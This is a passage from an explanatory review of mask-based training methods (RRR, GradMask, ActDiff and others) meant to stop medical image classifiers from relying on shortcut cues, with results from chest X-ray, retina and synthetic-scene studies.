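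In *Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) found that on real chest X-rays, better generalization and better saliency maps often did not occur together. They had expected networks trained to ignore everything outside the region marked by an expert to improve on both.

### Five ways to use a mask

They compared ordinary training of a ResNet-18 with five methods that use a mask only during training:

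- **RRR** ("right for the right reasons") is the original gradient penalty from Ross and colleagues.
- **GradMask** penalizes the gradient of the difference between the two class scores. If m is 1 inside the region and 0 outside, the penalty is λ‖(1 − m) ⊙ ∂|s₁ − s₀|/∂x‖. A pixel that raises both scores equally adds nothing, because it favors neither diagnosis.
- **ActDiff** makes a copy x̃ of each image with the pixels outside the region shuffled. It penalizes the distance ‖h(x) − h(x̃)‖ between the network's features for the two versions, without computing a saliency map. The network can still use anything that shuffling preserves, such as the background's average brightness.
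- **Adversarial training** adds a second network that tries to tell from the features whether the background was shuffled. The classifier learns features that fool it.
- **Masked training** shows the network only the shuffled copies and tests it on whole images.

GradMask's results were mixed from the start. In *GradMask*, Simpson, Dutil and colleagues (2019) trained on 64 or 128 medical images at a time. Average AUC rose on three of four datasets, with the largest gain from 0.809 to 0.836, but fell from 0.826 to 0.798 on the brain tumor dataset.

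Viviano and colleagues scored each saliency map by taking its highest-valued pixels, as many as the expert's region contained, and computing their intersection over union (IoU) with that region.

### Counting crosses

The first task was to classify synthetic pictures by whether they contained one or two crosses. In the training pictures, a small box appeared in the bottom left corner if there was one cross and in the bottom right corner if there were two. The validation and test pictures reversed the corners. The ordinary network learned to rely on the box's position and had an AUC of 0, meaning it ranked the test pictures in exactly the wrong order.

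ActDiff, adversarial training and masked training all taught the network to count crosses. RRR and GradMask kept it from relying on the box, but their training was unstable and they never performed as well. Across all runs, networks whose maps overlapped more with the crosses had a higher AUC, as one would expect if location separates the cue from the evidence.

Masked training was an exception because it generalized well even though its maps still highlighted the box. One plausible reason is that the edges of a box resemble the arms of a cross. If the box adds the same amount to the score in either corner, it appears on the map but doesn't change how the network ranks the pictures.

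### Two chest X-ray tasks

In the hospital task, the network had to recognize an enlarged heart. In training, 90% of the sick patients came from one X-ray collection, PadChest, and 10% came from a US National Institutes of Health (NIH) collection. The mask was a circle that excluded the edges of the image, where the collections visibly differed. In the view task, the network had to recognize pneumonia, and 90% of the positive training images had the same view (the direction in which the X-rays passed through the chest, either front to back or back to front). The masks for this task were boxes that experts drew around the signs of pneumonia.

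Both test sets reversed the link between the disease and the cue. Each task also had versions with no such link. The overlap values in the table were calculated using integrated gradients.

| Method | Hospital, AUC | Hospital, overlap | View, AUC | View, overlap | Hospital without link, AUC | View without link, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.93 | 0.76 |
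| RRR | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.02 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.05 | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| Masked | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.08 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

On the view task, ActDiff raised AUC from 0.20 to 0.68, while its overlap with the expert's boxes fell from 0.05 to 0.02. GradMask tied for the best overlap and was clearly ahead when the researchers used input gradients instead (0.17, compared with 0.10 for ordinary training), but GradMask's AUC of 0.49 was no better than guessing. On the hospital task, GradMask and ActDiff improved both measures. Masked training had the highest AUC there, although its overlap was about the same as that of ordinary training.

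Part of the gain on the view task requires no knowledge of pneumonia. A network that stopped using the view and learned nothing else would improve its AUC from 0.20 to 0.50, which could explain GradMask's result. The overlap scores are also hard to interpret because the boxes are small. Even the ordinary network trained without the link had an overlap of only 0.10, despite an AUC of 0.76.

Several methods hurt performance when there was no shortcut to remove. Masked training lowered AUC on the view task from 0.76 to 0.50, and ActDiff lowered it on the hospital task from 0.93 to 0.63. These methods are therefore risky when a developer doesn't know whether a dataset contains a shortcut.

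### Penalties that were almost switched off

Viviano and colleagues chose each method's settings by automatic search, and the chosen values make the methods harder to compare. For RRR, the search picked the smallest penalty weight allowed, 0.0001, on both tasks with a shortcut. The drop from 0.70 to 0.57 on the hospital task is therefore probably due more to other settings, such as a learning rate about 12 times lower than in ordinary training, than to the penalty.

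ActDiff's result is stranger, because when the researchers allowed much smaller weights, the search chose about 10⁻¹² for the view task and AUC was 0.71, slightly higher than before. They suggest that even a tiny weight constrains the network strongly when the boxes are small, but it is hard to see how a weight of 10⁻¹² could do so directly. A low learning rate is also an unlikely explanation, because the search for ordinary training could have chosen one too. Perhaps the shuffled copies still pass through the network and change the statistics used by its normalization layers. If so, much of ActDiff's gain on this task came from a side effect of the procedure, which would also be a failure of the third premise.

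The search also relied on validation images in which the link between disease and cue was reversed. The researchers repeated the experiment with validation images that shared the training bias, setting every penalty weight to 1 and leaving the other settings unchanged. On the view task, ordinary training scored 0.37, ActDiff scored 0.33, and no method exceeded 0.43. On the hospital task, GradMask (0.74) and masked training (0.78) still beat ordinary training (0.64). Viviano and colleagues recommend using validation data from a different environment, such as another hospital, which doesn't require knowing what the cue is.

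### A copy of the cue inside the region

Viviano and colleagues offer two explanations for the mismatch between maps and generalization. The first is that a convolutional filter applies the same weights everywhere in the image. A filter that learned to detect an edge of the heart inside the region will also respond to a similar edge at the shoulder, so a map can highlight the shoulder even if the network learned only from the heart.

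The second explanation is that the cue may also be present inside the region. Adding one input to the earlier linear example shows why no penalty on the outside can fix this. The true feature is x₁ = y, and the cue x₂ = 2y lies outside the allowed region. Now let x₃ = 2y be a copy of the cue inside it. Ordinary training from zero gives weights proportional to (1, 2, 2). The explanation penalty acts only on w₂ and drives it to zero, while w₁ and w₃ keep growing in the ratio 1 to 2. The logit becomes

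a · y + 2a · 2y = 5ay.

The penalty is now zero, and the allowed region's share of the input gradient has risen from 60% to 100%. But if both copies of the cue flip, the logit is ay − 4ay = −3ay, and the model gets every example wrong, as it did in the two-feature example without a penalty. The allowed region carries information about the forbidden one, much as a leaking concept score does in a bottleneck.

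If only x₂ flips, the penalized model is right every time. A mask therefore protects against a shortcut such as a letter in the corner of an X-ray, but not against a scanner's grain, which also covers the heart.

### Tests with the cue on the object

Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting (2020), in *Right for the Right Concept*, tested this case with computer-generated scenes of geometric objects. In their dataset CLEVR-Hans3, one of the three classes always contains a large cube and a large cylinder. The cube is always gray in the training set but has a random color in the test set. An outline of the cube can't exclude its color.

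The researchers outlined the relevant objects in every training image and penalized the difference between the outlines and the network's Grad-CAM maps. The maps shifted to the right objects, but test accuracy barely changed, from 70.3% to 70.8%. Accuracy on validation images with the cue was 99.7%.

They then used a model that first describes each object by its shape, size, material and color, and classifies the scene from those descriptions. Its test accuracy was 81.7% without feedback and 91.3% when the researchers supplied the correct rules in terms of these attributes. A single instruction never to use the color gray raised accuracy on the class with the gray cube from 53.0% to 83.5%. This approach needs a module that already recognizes the attributes, which Stammer and colleagues trained on labeled scenes. Outlines did help on a version with seven classes, where they raised accuracy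 from 84.5% to 89.3%.

In *Mask of truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) trained networks to detect glaucoma in photographs of the retina. Doctors judge how much of the optic disc is filled by its central cup, but the disc's size alone is not a sign of the disease. One network saw only the disc, with everything else blacked out, and had an AUC of 0.78. When the researchers slightly enlarged the visible area for one class only, AUC rose to 1.0, which suggests that the network was using size. A saliency map centered on the disc would still have looked correct.

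Two other methods do not require marking regions of the input. In *From Hope to Safety*, Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023) find a direction in the network's internal features that represents the bias and penalize the model's sensitivity along it. They point out that marking parts of the input is possible only for biases with a particular location, and they report reducing biases in skin-lesion images and bone-age X-rays. *RoentMod* (2025) edits chest X-rays to show an additional disease, then trains on the edited scans. This mostly corrected the shortcuts it tested and raised AUC by 3–19% on two collections. But because each edit added only one finding, the trained model tended to miss a disease when another was present.

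### Medical studies since 2024

Viviano and colleagues caution that they used small samples and large, deliberately created shifts. Later work with more images and naturally occurring differences between hospitals gives region guidance more support. *Improving deep neural network generalization and robustness to background bias* (Bassi, Dertkigil and Cavalli, 2024) penalizes relevance outside the lungs, computed with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), as in CFT. In its training data, different diagnoses came from different databases, so a network could identify the source instead of the disease. The table gives AUC on X-rays from other sources.

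| Method | COVID-19 | Tuberculosis |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.808 | 0.576 |
| RRR | 0.775 | 0.728 |
| Lungs cut out before classification | 0.833 | 0.667 |
| LRP penalty (ISNet) | 0.952 | 0.809 |

The LRP penalty did best on both diseases, even though the lung masks for COVID-19 came from a segmentation network, so much of the shortcut must have been outside the lungs. These external images are an easier test than images in which the link between shortcut and diagnosis is reversed, because the grain of a training hospital's scanner is more likely to be uninformative in external images than to point to the wrong diagnosis.

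The attribution method also affected the results. Bassi and colleagues ran a test in which geometric shapes outside the lungs revealed the diagnosis during training. Switching the shapes between classes lowered the F1 score from 0.54 to 0.42 for a version that used Input × Gradient instead of LRP, while the LRP version stayed at 0.775. In *Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks*, Bassi, Decherchi and Cavalli (2024) sped up the LRP method and again reported better COVID-19 detection on external data than several competing models.

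The chest X-ray experiments of Sourget and colleagues confirm that there are strong cues outside the lungs. With a rectangle around the lungs blacked out in both training and testing, their network still had an AUC of 0.74 for pneumonia. A radiology resident identified only 2 of 35 cases of disease in images without the lungs. Networks trained on the lungs alone had AUCs of only 0.53 to 0.60 on another hospital's images, but these were whole X-rays, which the networks had never seen, so the low scores may not be due to hospital-specific cues in the lungs. Bassi and colleagues found that switching to whole images was enough to lower the F1 score of a network trained on cut-out lungs from 0.645 to 0.217.

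Some newer results don't settle the question because they don't test for a shortcut. In *Learning To Focus*, Hossain, Rahman and colleagues (2026) give a segmenter phrases such as "lungs" and penalize a classifier when its average Grad-CAM value is higher outside the segmented region than inside. Accuracy improved in nearly all their comparisons, for example from 80.6% to 88.3% for a ResNet on a large chest X-ray dataset. But they tested on ordinary test splits and artificially blurred or noisy images, where cues specific to a hospital could still help the classifier.

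Their penalty can also miss a small cue. Suppose the lungs fill 30% of an image with a saliency of 0.1, and a printed letter outside them fills 2% with a saliency of 1. The letter has 40% of the total saliency, but the background average is only 0.02/0.70 ≈ 0.03, so the penalty is zero. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the diagnosis depends on a particular anatomical region. *MedSAM-based lung masking for multi-label chest X-ray classification* (2025) found that the value of removing everything outside the lungs depended on the network and the diagnostic task, and that looser masks did less damage.

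Saliency maps have also done poorly at diagnosing errors, which Viviano and colleagues doubted they could do. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two networks on NIH X-rays and tested them on images from NIH and from hospitals in California and Vietnam. They measured how concentrated each saliency map was on the chest and used this to separate correct positive findings from false alarms. For the convolutional network, this measure had an AUC of 0.48 at NIH, 0.49 in California and 0.62 in Vietnam. The network's own confidence did better at all three, with AUCs of 0.65, 0.61 and 0.69.

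Adding the saliency measure to an error detector calibrated at NIH raised its AUC by at most about 0.01, and in Vietnam it made the convolutional network's detector worse. Chapagai and colleagues explain that confident false alarms, like correct findings, usually come from strong evidence inside the chest.
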